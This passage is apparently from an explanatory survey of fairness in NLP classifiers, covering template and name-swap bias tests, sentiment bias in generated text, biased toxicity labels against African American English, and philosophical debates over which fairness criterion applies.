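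Systems with no consistent gender difference could still score the male and female versions of a sentence differently. On anger, 12 systems favoured neither gender consistently, yet their scores for the two versions differed by about 0.04 on average. That was roughly twice the difference in the systems that consistently rated the female version as angrier. The 12 systems' differences ran in both directions and cancelled out. Most of the systems that passed the test also did poorly on ordinary tweets.

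Kiritchenko and Mohammad could not trace the causes, because the teams had used many different resources. Their own simple system, which learned only from words in the competition's tweets, had tiny racial differences, and on anger, fear, sadness and positive sentiment these were in the opposite direction from those in most systems. The common pattern therefore probably came from other sources, such as the word lists and pretrained components that many teams had added.

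The wording of a template can also change the result. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, wrote 40 paraphrases of seven of these templates and used them to test one sentiment model for gender bias. For example, "The situation makes [person] feel sad" became "[Person] is feeling sad due to the situation". The result changed for 13 of the 40. In nine cases a significant difference in favour of men disappeared, in three a new one appeared, and in one the difference reversed. A small change in scores may be enough to gain or lose statistical significance, so only the reversal clearly contradicts the original result. Still, a developer who used one template to choose between two models could easily choose the wrong one.

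Results for newer models also depend on wording. In *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026) had six language models complete sentences by choosing between two first names. Across 300,000 responses, the models tended to prefer names that were popular, older, associated with white people and less stereotypically male, but the preferences varied greatly with the sentence. One remedy is to test more kinds of sentence. In *BTC-SAM* (2025), a language model writes test sentences about a chosen group and theme, then rewrites each one to refer to a different group.

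### Swapping names in sentences people wrote

Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell (2019), in *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases*, avoided templates altogether. They took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources, including Reddit and a fitness forum, and replaced a pronoun in each comment with the names of controversial public figures. They then calculated three quantities:

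- **Score sensitivity** is the average change in score when one particular name replaces the pronoun.
- **Score deviation** is the standard deviation of a comment's scores across all the names, averaged over comments.
- **Score range** is a comment's highest score minus its lowest, averaged over comments.

The average range was between 0.10 and 0.12 for a toxicity model and between 0.36 and 0.42 for a sentiment model. The sentiment scale ran from −1 to +1, twice as wide as the toxicity scale, so the sentiment figures should be halved for comparison, to between 0.18 and 0.21. Even then, changing the name shifted sentiment scores about 1.7 times as much as toxicity scores. These figures probably overstate the effect of ordinary names, because the researchers chose people likely to have strong associations, and because a range can only grow as more names are tested.

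The names that worsened a sentence's score differed between the two models. "I hate Rihanna" had a lower toxicity score than "I hate Justin Timberlake" (0.69 compared with 0.90) but a more negative sentiment score (−0.60 compared with −0.30).

To see how often swaps changed decisions, Prabhakaran and colleagues compared the toxicity model's flags before and after each swap:

label distance = 1 − (comments flagged both times ÷ comments flagged at least once)

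This distance was between 0.10 and 0.40, depending on the threshold. They took it to mean that roughly 10% to 40% of flagged comments could change label, but the distance overstates that share. If a model flags 100 comments before the swap and 100 after it, with 80 in common, the distance is 1 − 80/120, or 0.33, although only 20% of the originally flagged comments are no longer flagged.

Some names should change a sentence's score. Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that comparing someone to Hitler differs from comparing them to Gandhi, but they expect such cases to matter less in averages over many varied sentences.

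Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, instead screened out sentences that a swap would make false or ungrammatical. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 news sentences and asked seven language models, in six languages, to classify the sentiment towards the person named. For each sentence they calculated the entropy of the answers, which is zero if every name gets the same label and highest if the labels split evenly. All 42 combinations of model and language gave inconsistent labels. The models tended to rate sentences as more positive about left-wing and centrist politicians and more negative about right-wing and far-right ones. Larger models were more accurate but had stronger political biases.

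Replacing each politician with an invented person of the same gender, age and country made the models more consistent on the swap test and, in most cases, slightly more accurate. Unlike in the restaurant example, the two goals did not conflict, because the correct answer depended only on the sentence. Women's names still scored slightly higher than men's, and Russian and other non-Western names slightly lower.

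### The sentiment of what a model writes

The tone of text generated by a language model can also depend on whom the text is about. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, had GPT-2 continue the sentence "My friend is a baker, and we" 1,000 times, then did the same with "an accountant". The texts about accountants were more negative.

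Comparing average scores would miss some differences. If every text about bakers scores 0.5, while half of those about accountants score 0.1 and half 0.9, the averages match but the texts differ greatly. Huang and colleagues therefore used the Wasserstein-1 distance, which compares whole distributions:

distance = average over all thresholds t of |share of A's texts scoring above t − share of B's texts scoring above t|

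The distance is also the smallest average amount that A's scores would have to move to become B's. In the example above, every score must move by 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. For GPT-2's bakers and accountants, it was 0.13. A distance of zero means demographic parity at every threshold.

They built two measures from this distance. The individual measure compares texts that continue the same prompt with different words filled in, and averages over all word pairs and prompts. The group measure pools each group's texts across prompts, compares them with the combined texts about all groups, and averages over groups. Suppose one prompt yields texts scoring 0.8 for bakers and 0.4 for accountants, and another yields the reverse. The individual measure is 0.4, but the group measure is zero because the differences cancel.

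Huang and colleagues then trained their own language models with a penalty for treating different occupations, countries or names differently. One version penalised any difference in the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the other only differences related to sentiment. Both reduced the bias, but the texts had less to do with the prompt. For a model trained on news articles and prompted with occupations, the results were:

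| Training | Continuations relevant to the prompt | Continuations mentioning the occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Weak penalty on sentiment | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Strong penalty on sentiment | 8.4% | 2.4% |
| Strong penalty on any difference | 5.9% | 1.8% |

The usual measure of how well a language model predicts text hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the loss. With an even stronger penalty on any difference, the model produced similar outputs by ignoring the prompt. It wrote almost the same irrelevant text, beginning "back for a hiring and replication at the SureStart", whether the prompt mentioned a new job as a sheriff or as a designer.

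When people judged the sentiment, the sentiment penalty reduced the distance between texts about designers and accountants from 0.333 to 0.056, and between texts about Libya and Iceland from 0.291 to 0.155. The second gap less clearly ought to close, because news about a country at war is grimmer than news about one at peace, and a model that wrote equally cheerfully about both would misinform its readers. Huang and colleagues leave it to others, such as regulators, to specify which differences should disappear.

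Later studies have examined the tone models use when they address or describe particular people. In *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction*, Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 for career advice, changing only the user's stated age, gender and origin. Neither model refused anyone, but GPT-4 used more cautious words such as "might" with younger men, and Llama's sentiment varied more between identities.

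*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) measured sentiment in explanations that language models wrote for unfavourable decisions about people such as students and loan applicants. The score was the number of positive words minus the number of negative words, divided by their total. A comparison between groups found that explanations about girls scored higher than those about boys. Relabelling the girls as boys lowered their average from 0.44 to 0.36, the boys' level, which showed that the label had caused the gap, rather than better records among the girls. When the models were not given the student's sex, there was no significant gap.

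### One model, several verdicts

Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, searched 146 papers and found 26 measures that compare a system's performance across groups. They showed that 22 are versions of three general forms:

- **Pairwise comparison** takes the difference between every two groups and averages the results. Huang and colleagues' individual measure is an example.
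- **Background comparison** sets each group against a reference, such as the whole test set or the original sentence before a swap. Examples include Dixon and colleagues' sums of error differences and Garg and colleagues' swap gap.
- **Multi-group comparison** calculates one number from all the groups at once, such as the score range in perturbation sensitivity analysis.

Within each form, a researcher still has to choose what to measure for each group, such as an error rate or a set of scores, and how to compare the results.

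Suppose that a sentiment system recognises 90% of positive sentences about most groups but only 60% of those about one group, and that the test has equally many sentences about each. The verdict depends on the form, and on how many groups the researcher includes:

| Measure | Three groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, averaged | 20 points | 6 points |
| Background, averaged | 13.3 points | 5.4 points |
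| Background, added up | 40 points | 54 points |
| Multi-group, highest minus lowest | 30 points | 30 points |

Adding groups makes the problem look smaller when results are averaged and larger when they are summed, although the system treats the disadvantaged group the same as before. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore recommend averaging the results instead of summing them, and also reporting the result for each group.

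They compared the measures on sentiment classifiers using templates that named groups by gender, religion, disability and other characteristics. One classifier was unusually likely to misread positive sentences about cisgender people as negative, but not to misread negative ones as positive. The difference in false negative rates therefore showed a marked bias, which a check of false positive rates alone would have missed.

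Expressed as a ratio rather than a difference, a small gap between women's and men's names looked large because both error rates were low. Nationality had the least effect of any characteristic on the classifiers' results, yet in a significance test of a classifier that could also answer "neutral", the chance of differences that large arising by luck was less than one in a trillion. Even a trivial difference can pass a significance test, because the test shows only how confident one can be that a difference exists.

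Czarnowska and colleagues advise deciding what to measure based on the harm a mistake would do. They suggest that in sentiment analysis, classifying praise of a group as criticism can be worse than the reverse, because it can reinforce negative stereotypes.

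## When the labels themselves are biased or disputed

In most toxicity datasets, the label records the opinion of a few paid raters. Equalized odds, calibration and predictive parity are all computed as if that opinion were the truth. Demographic parity and the swap test do not use labels. If raters judge one group's texts more harshly than another's, an auditor who relies on their labels can mistake a fair classifier for a biased one, or the reverse.

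### A perfect classifier that looks unfair

Suppose two groups of authors each write 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic. Raters label the first group's comments correctly. They also recognise the second group's toxic comments, but they mistake 90 of its 900 benign comments for toxic because of the group's dialect. The second group's recorded base rate is therefore 19%, although its true rate is 10%, the same as the first group's.

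Now compare a classifier that is right about every comment with one that reproduces the raters' labels. These are the results for the second group:

| | Accurate classifier, by raters' labels | Accurate classifier, in truth | Copying classifier, by raters' labels | Copying classifier, in truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 10% | 10% | 19% | 19% |
| Toxic comments missed | 47% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
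| Benign comments wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Flags that are correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% |

Both classifiers are perfect for the first group. By the raters' labels, the accurate classifier violates equalized odds, because it seems to miss 90 of the second group's 190 toxic comments and none of the first group's. It also seems badly calibrated, because the raters labeled as toxic 10% of the second group's comments that it scored 0. A developer who tried to correct these apparent faults would make the classifier flag harmless comments.

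The copying classifier appears faultless. It flags the two groups at different rates, 10% and 19%, but an auditor who trusted the labels would attribute this to different base rates.

The labelling errors also create an apparent conflict between criteria. An imperfect classifier's flags may be equally reliable for both groups and catch the same share of each group's toxic comments. If the recorded base rates are 10% and 19%, Chouldechova's equation then implies that its false positive rate is 2.1 times as high for the second group. With correct labels, the two false positive rates would be equal. Labelling errors cause the whole conflict in this example, and they may cause part of it in real data.

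In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) examined which fairness criteria still hold despite such errors. They imagine a firm choosing among applicants, using records in which earlier assessors wrongly marked some qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. If the firm uses these records to achieve either demographic parity or equal acceptance rates for qualified people in each group, its decisions also meet that criterion when judged by applicants' true qualifications. The same is not guaranteed for equalized odds. Accepting a qualified applicant corresponds to leaving a benign comment up, so in moderation the second criterion becomes equal false positive rates.

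That result assumes that the errors fall on qualified people at random, so that those still marked as qualified are a representative sample. Otherwise, measured error rates can be wrong. For example, the copying classifier flags exactly the benign comments that the raters mislabelled, so its measured false positive rate is zero although its true rate is 10%.

Nobody has the true labels for real data, but researchers can corrupt good labels on purpose and measure the effect. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports such a test on programs that outline parts of a picture. As corruption rose from 50% to 75% on one dataset, the accuracy gap between groups fell from 11.4 to 10.0 percentage points when measured against the corrupted labels, but rose from 5.5 to 17.0 when measured against the clean ones.

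### Toxicity labels and African American English

The best evidence of biased labels in toxicity datasets concerns African American English. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, studied two collections of tweets that online workers had labelled. They used a program to estimate each tweet's dialect from its words, and found that tweets that looked more like African American English were more likely to carry the label "offensive" or "abusive" (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection and measured its false positive rates:

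| Training data | Wrongly labelled as | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24,783 tweets | Offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 99,996 tweets | Abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |

These rates cover only tweets that the raters had not given the label in question. The classifiers had therefore learned to associate the dialect with toxicity and did so even where the raters had not. If the raters had also mislabelled some harmless tweets, the true rates were probably higher, because the classifiers probably flagged many of those too.

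In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained simple classifiers on five Twitter datasets, including versions of these two. They ran the classifiers on tweets by people whose wording resembled that used in Black or white neighbourhoods. One classifier labelled 17.3% of the Black-aligned tweets offensive, compared with 6.5% of the white-aligned ones. The rate was significantly higher for Black-aligned tweets in nine of 11 such comparisons.

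Nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so the figures are flagging rates, and a real difference in content could explain some of the gap. To reduce this problem, Davidson and colleagues compared tweets containing the same word. Most of the gaps shrank and a few reversed, but many remained. Among tweets with a common sexist insult, for example, one classifier flagged 7.4% of the Black-aligned tweets as hate speech and 2.7% of the white-aligned ones. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out real differences.

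An experiment by Sap and colleagues shows more directly that the labels depend on what raters know. Separate sets of workers rated the same 1,351 tweets. One set saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third had instructions to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how many of their ratings of tweets in African American English were a definite "yes":

| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
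|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does this offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

The words were the same each time, so the extra information must have changed the ratings. That does not prove the new ratings were better. About 75% of the workers were white, and some may have held back for fear of seeming prejudiced. In their survey of bias in toxic speech detection, Garg and colleagues call information about speakers "a double-edged sword", because it can help raters understand a comment but also bring out their prejudices.

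A classifier can learn a skew in the labels without any information about who wrote the texts. In *The Authors Matter*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2021) built a training set in which 80% of white authors' tweets were hate speech, compared with 20% of other authors' tweets. Their classifier wrongly flagged 80% of the harmless tweets by white authors and 2% of those by others. They deliberately made the skew extreme, and created it by selecting tweets rather than through rating errors, but mislabelled tweets would give a classifier the same pattern to learn.

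Developers can try to keep a classifier from relying on dialect even when the labels are biased. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, did this with adversarial training, which penalises a classifier for using signs of the dialect. They report far fewer false positives on African American English and only a slight loss of performance. Some of that measured loss may come from the classifier no longer repeating the raters' mistakes, which lowers its agreement with their labels.

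### What studies of 2025 and 2026 find

Researchers increasingly use language models as raters, which can carry the same bias into new datasets. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models on 20 short messages, each written in both Standard American English and African American English. Eighteen models labeled the African American English versions toxic more often, and the average difference across all 19 was 9.1 percentage points. The test was small, and all the messages expressed frustration or confrontation, so it does not show how large the gap would be on ordinary posts.

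In a related test of hiring, all 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as slightly more employable than people with white names, but they rated people whose introductions were in African American English as much less employable, by 30.5 points on average. A check that used only names would have missed this bias. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the kind of bias that is easiest to audit.

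When Ghimire tested the older model toxic-bert, its "identity hate" scores were 8.8 times as high for African American English as for Standard American English, a much wider gap than for toxicity in general.

Commercial moderation services make related mistakes. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent more than five million queries to five services, including ones from OpenAI, Amazon and Google. The services too often flagged reclaimed slurs and replies that argued against hate speech, and missed hatred expressed without slurs, especially when it targeted LGBTQ people.

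Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the company Tuteliq, compared how well five openly available systems and native speakers of 11 languages could tell harmful messages from harmless ones that looked similar. The system did worse than an individual native speaker in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. They also found that the language a system handled worst could look the most fairly treated if one counted only false positives. A system that rarely flags anything in a language will wrongly flag few harmless messages, but it will also catch few harmful ones.

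### Raters' own identity and beliefs

Some disagreement between raters is carelessness, but much of it follows from who they are and what they believe. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts and to answer questions about their views. For the posts that expressed prejudice against Black people, these were the correlations with how racist a rater found them:

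| Rater's characteristic | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Believes that hate speech does harm | +0.53 |
| Politically conservative | −0.44 |
| Believes that offensive speech should be free | −0.47 |
| Scores high on a scale of racist beliefs | −0.57 |

Raters' beliefs were much more weakly related to their ratings of posts in African American English. The correlation between racist beliefs and rating these posts as racist was only 0.09. In a second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, conservative raters found posts in the dialect more offensive and more racist.

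The raters' race made only a modest difference. Black raters found the anti-Black posts slightly more offensive than white raters did (3.85 compared with 3.59 out of 5). But in the first study the two groups did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English.

A classifier trained on pooled ratings may reflect some raters' views more than others'. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated more strongly with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with those of people who scored low (0.17). The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

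### Whose labels should count

Researchers usually combine the ratings into one label by averaging them or taking a majority vote, but some discard disputed comments. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) left out comments from Civil Comments that between 10% and 50% of raters had called toxic. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes the cases on which people disagree.

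Sap and colleagues recommend keeping the disagreement and training models to predict how particular raters, or raters with particular identities or beliefs, would label a text. They also point to "digital juries", in which a platform chooses the mix of people whose judgment should count and the model predicts their verdict.

Suppose ten people rate a comment in African American English. The two who speak the dialect call it benign, and six of the other eight call it toxic. A majority vote labels the comment toxic. A model that predicted ratings separately for each group would predict that 0% of speakers and 75% of others find it toxic. If the platform gives the two groups equal weight, the average is 37.5%, and the comment is labeled benign.

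The same method could give more weight to gay raters when a comment is about gay people. The argument is that members of a group are better able to recognise a coded insult, or a slur used in friendship, and that they bear the consequences if the platform misjudges a comment. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) sets out a way to test whether group members label comments differently from other raters, by recruiting one pool of African American raters, one of LGBTQ raters and a control pool of people who are neither.

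Changing the weights given to raters also changes the base rates, which changes the size of the conflict between fairness criteria. A classifier may have equal error rates across groups by one panel's labels and unequal ones by another's. Modelling raters separately makes these differences visible, but someone still has to decide which panel's labels to use when the platform removes a comment.

A platform also cannot assume that choosing the right raters will remove the bias. Race did not predict ratings of the dialect, so hiring more Black raters might change those labels very little. Sap and colleagues suggest including people who speak the dialect or understand that its markers are not toxic in themselves. Choosing raters who oppose racism may not be enough either. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets that Davidson and colleagues used, and the classifier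 trained on it still classified Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones.

### Are the differences in base rates real?

Even perfect labels would leave some groups with higher base rates of toxic text. Xu and colleagues give two reasons why text in African American English or about minorities is so often labelled toxic. Raters who do not know the dialect misjudge it, and people direct a lot of abuse at marginalised groups. Correcting the labels would remove only the first cause, and the impossibility theorem applies to whatever difference in base rates remains.

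Which explanation is more plausible depends on whether a text is linked to a group by its dialect or by mentioning the group. Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, though they say checking this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. There is no similar reason to expect equal base rates of toxicity among comments that mention different groups, because bigots target some groups more than others.

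In Civil Comments, 28.4% of comments about gay people are labelled toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. A rough calculation, assuming raters missed no toxic comments, shows how much labelling error would explain this gap. If the true rate for both were 8%, raters must have mislabelled 22% of the benign comments about gay people. If they had mislabelled 5%, the true rate for comments about gay people would still be 24.6%.

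Better labels could widen a gap in base rates between groups. If raters overlook subtle attacks on Black people, as raters with racist beliefs tend to do, the true base rate of attacks in comments about Black people is higher than the recorded one.

Equal base rates would not guarantee equal error rates, as *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) showed with COMPAS data. The label in that data counts only new arrests, and police may be less likely to catch white offenders. The researchers left the labels for Black defendants unchanged and supposed that white defendants had actually reoffended as often as Black defendants, which would mean that another 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught.

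The racial gaps grew under most assumptions about who these hidden offenders were. With ProPublica's figures, their formulas give a true false positive rate of at most 29% for white defendants, compared with 45% for Black defendants. The false negative rate would be at least 37% for white defendants, compared with 28% for Black defendants. With equal base rates, the theorem would no longer show that these gaps are unavoidable, so they would be stronger evidence against the program.

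### Telling bias from a real difference

The recorded data cannot show which explanation is right. In the example at the start of this section, 190 of the second group's 1,000 comments are labelled toxic, and the number would be the same if the group had really written 190 toxic comments. *How to be fair?* (2024) gives a mathematical test of whether biased labelling could have produced a given dataset if the groups' true base rates were equal. The test can show that this explanation is improbable, but a dataset that passes may still reflect a real difference between the groups.

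Even if every label is correct, a group's base rate in a dataset can be far from its rate on the platform because of how researchers collect texts. Garg and colleagues note that at most about 3% of tweets are harmful, so researchers find enough examples by searching for words that are likely to appear in them. In the smaller of the two collections that Sap and colleagues studied, 77% of the tweets were labeled "offensive". Davidson and colleagues explain that African American English is overrepresented in that collection because some of the search terms are common in the dialect.

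A platform could check its labels by having people who know the dialect and the conversation relabel a random sample of comments. In the example, they would find that 90 of the second group's 190 toxic labels were wrong. Researchers can also give raters the same message in two dialects, as Törnberg did with language models, so that differences in content cannot explain a difference in labels. This test reveals bias in the raters, but it cannot measure how much toxic text each group writes or receives.

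Sorting texts by topic can show where to check for biased labels. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (2020) reports that tweets on some topics were both strongly associated with African American English and unusually likely to be labeled abusive. Someone still has to read the tweets to see whether they are abusive.

If no better labels are available, an auditor can calculate how much labelling error would overturn a finding, as Fogliato and colleagues did. A gap that would disappear if raters had mislabelled 1% of benign comments is weak evidence of a real difference, while a gap that would disappear only if they had mislabelled 22% is stronger evidence.

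All these methods assume that a comment is either toxic or not, whatever the raters think. That is reasonable for a threat. But a comment is usually defined as toxic if it would drive someone out of a discussion, which can depend on the reader. When well-informed people disagree for this reason, relabelling cannot uncover one true base rate, because each group of readers has its own.

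## Arguments over which criterion fairness requires

Even if an auditor had correct labels and could measure how often a classifier is wrong about each group, people would still disagree about which kind of equality fairness requires. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have argued about this since the COMPAS dispute, mostly using examples from courts, medicine and lending. Some think fairness requires none of the usual equalities and that judging everyone by the same standard is enough.

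### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, start from the costs of mistakes. Applied to moderation, their reasoning is short. Suppose a wrong flag costs c1, a miss costs c2, and a comment has a chance r of being toxic. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − r) × c1, and leaving it up has an expected cost of r × c2. Flagging is therefore at least as good when:

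r ≥ c1/(c1 + c2)

If wrongly removing a harmless comment is twice as bad as missing a toxic one, the threshold is 2/3. Group membership does not appear in the formula, so the best threshold is the same for every group. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives a more general version that also counts the benefits of correct decisions.

The three-score example shows what follows. There, comments about nurses and about gay people score 0.05, 0.5 or 0.8, and the scores are calibrated for both groups. A threshold of 2/3 flags only the comments that score 0.8. The table compares this with the cheapest way of equalising false positive rates, counting 2 for each wrong flag and 1 for each miss:

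| | One threshold, nurses | One threshold, gay people | Equal false positive rates, nurses | Equal false positive rates, gay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments flagged | 10 | 180 | 60 | 105 |
| Wrong flags | 2 | 36 | 27 | 21 |
| Toxic comments missed | 72 | 140 | 47 | 200 |
| False positive rate | 0.2% | 5.0% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Total cost | 76 | 212 | 101 | 242 |

Equalising the error rates makes outcomes worse for both groups. The platform has to leave up 75 comments about gay people that are each 80% likely to be toxic, and remove 50 comments about nurses that are each only 50% likely to be toxic. Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly argue that equalising error rates in court and bank decisions can harm both minority and majority groups.

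The argument has four premises:

1. The score is the true chance of toxicity, given everything the platform knows about the comment.
2. A wrong flag costs the same whichever group the comment mentions, and so does a miss.
3. The cost of one decision does not depend on the others.
4. Fairness means holding everyone to the same standard, however the mistakes fall.

A calibrated score does not necessarily give the true chance, since it can ignore most of the text, and biased labels distort any estimate. The best estimate may also depend on the group. In Broward County, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a single threshold on that score holds women to a stricter standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore accept scores that take sex into account, as some courts in Wisconsin do. A moderation system built this way could score an ambiguous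 sentence higher because it mentions gay people, which would fail the swap test.

It is also doubtful that an error does equal harm in every group. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that detaining a Black defendant might do more social harm than detaining a white one, which could justify separate thresholds. Similarly, a missed insult may do more harm to people who already receive many. If a miss did 3 units of harm for comments about gay people, and a wrong flag still did 2, the threshold for those comments would fall to 0.4. The platform would then also flag those scored 0.5, raising their false positive rate from 5% to 20%. Accounting for a group's greater vulnerability can therefore make error rates less equal.

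Decisions are also not always independent. A user may tolerate one insult but leave the site after the tenth, so the value of removing an insult depends on how many others get through. Corbett-Davies and Goel concede that such effects limit the use of threshold rules, but deny that equal error rates would handle them better.

The premise about a common standard is the hardest to settle. With one threshold, 36 of the 38 wrong flags are on comments about gay people. Corbett-Davies and Goel can answer that nobody faced a stricter rule. But someone who wrote a harmless comment may also feel entitled to the same chance of not being flagged as anyone else who wrote one.

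### Why one standard produces unequal errors

Lawyers and economists who look for discrimination usually examine marginal cases, which are those close to the decision threshold. For example, they ask whether the least suspicious person police search in one group is as suspicious as the least suspicious person they search in another. Error rates also count cases far from the threshold, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

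In a 2023 revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues use diabetes testing to show that applying the same risk threshold to everyone can produce different false positive rates across groups. They estimated risk from age, body mass index and race, using a survey of about 15,000 American adults. About 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of white Americans had the disease. If doctors test everyone with a risk of at least 1.5%, they test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Among people without diabetes, they test 79% of Asian Americans and 67% of white Americans, so the false positive rates differ by 12 percentage points.

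To test 75% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lower it to 1% for white Americans. Some Asian Americans who should be tested would then be missed, and some white Americans would be tested unnecessarily. The researchers prove that for almost every set of risk distributions, the best single threshold violates both demographic parity and equal false positive rates. They mention a failed 2019 Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates in tools for assessing defendants before trial.

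The false positive rate can also improve for bad reasons. Corbett-Davies and Goel deliberately made risk estimates for Black defendants in Broward County less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people and giving them all the average. The false positive rates of Black and white defendants became equal when the AUC for Black defendants had fallen from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The rate for Black defendants would also fall if police arrested more Black people for minor drug offences and courts released them before trial, because more harmless people would be arrested but no more would be detained.

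Infra-marginality is equally a problem for predictive parity, the measure Northpointe used to defend COMPAS. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) examined tests that compare how often decisions about each group succeed, such as how often borrowers repay their loans. Using data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, they found that these comparisons can mislead in practice, and they developed a method that estimates the decision thresholds directly.

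A platform cannot simply attribute its unequal error rates to infra-marginality, however, because a higher false positive rate may mean either that a group has a higher base rate or that it faces a lower threshold, as Corbett-Davies and Goel point out. An auditor needs trustworthy risk estimates to tell which, and these are hard to get when the labels are disputed. The amount of infra-marginality also depends on the classifier's accuracy. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, more accurate classifiers have less of it, and that an inaccurate one necessarily has some.

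### People, coins and rooms

The diabetes example leaves open whether unequal base rates are the only cause of the problem. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden devised a case in which they are equal. Each person receives a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5, and no other method could predict more accurately.

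Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels imply, each room has 10 heads among its 20 people, and the results are:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people whose coins land heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people whose coins land tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
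| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Predictions of heads that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| Predictions of tails that are correct | 87.5% | 60% |
| Share predicted to land heads | 60% | 50% |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria that researchers have proposed, and the algorithm violates all of them except calibration within groups. Error rates differ between the rooms because room B's coins all have a chance of heads close to 0.5, where predictions often fail, while most of room A's coins are clear cases.

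According to this argument, the algorithm is perfectly fair to everyone in both rooms, because it uses only the coin, and the room has no influence on the coin. Yet it violates the ten criteria. If a perfectly fair algorithm can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion. The conclusion is that fairness requires none of the ten.

One could deny that the algorithm is fair because predictions without consequences are neither fair nor unfair. Hedden replies that beliefs can wrong people even if nobody acts on them, as when someone assumes a Black guest at a club works there. He adds that one could attach prizes to the predictions without making them unfair to the people in either room.

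Other critics accept the conclusion about coins but doubt that it applies to people. In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply by Eleonora Viganò, Hertweck and two colleagues. They distinguish predictions based on facts about one individual from predictions based on data about similar people, and argue that different criteria may apply to each. Predictions about a coin are of the first kind, because the coin's label describes that coin. A toxicity classifier makes the second kind, because it judges a comment using data about other people's comments, and so a harmless comment can be removed because of what others wrote.

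Hedden has a second version of the case that partly answers this objection. In it, a well-calibrated algorithm predicts, say, whether real people will repay a loan, and the people are then assigned to rooms at random. Error rates may still differ between the rooms, but the algorithm is not unfair to anyone because of their room. However, random assignment removes what makes social groups matter. In large random groups the gaps would usually be tiny and accidental, whereas gaps between social groups can persist for decades and may result from past injustice.

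The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes several philosophers who build on this difference. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue that some reasons to care about unequal performance depend on the groups' actual history and do not hold in every possible world. In their view, a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve its accuracy for that group without unreasonably worsening predictions for others. Hedden's case cannot refute a requirement that applies only to disadvantaged groups, since neither room is disadvantaged. Hedden says the case is unrealistic and claims only that it disproves requirements meant to hold for every group.

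The case also gives calibration little support, because the algorithm's scores are the true chances and so could not have failed the criterion. The case also satisfies a criterion proposed by Benjamin Eva, which requires the differences between groups' average scores to match the differences between their base rates. Both rooms have an average score of 0.5 and a base rate of 50%. Any score that is calibrated within groups meets Eva's criterion, because each group's average score equals its base rate.

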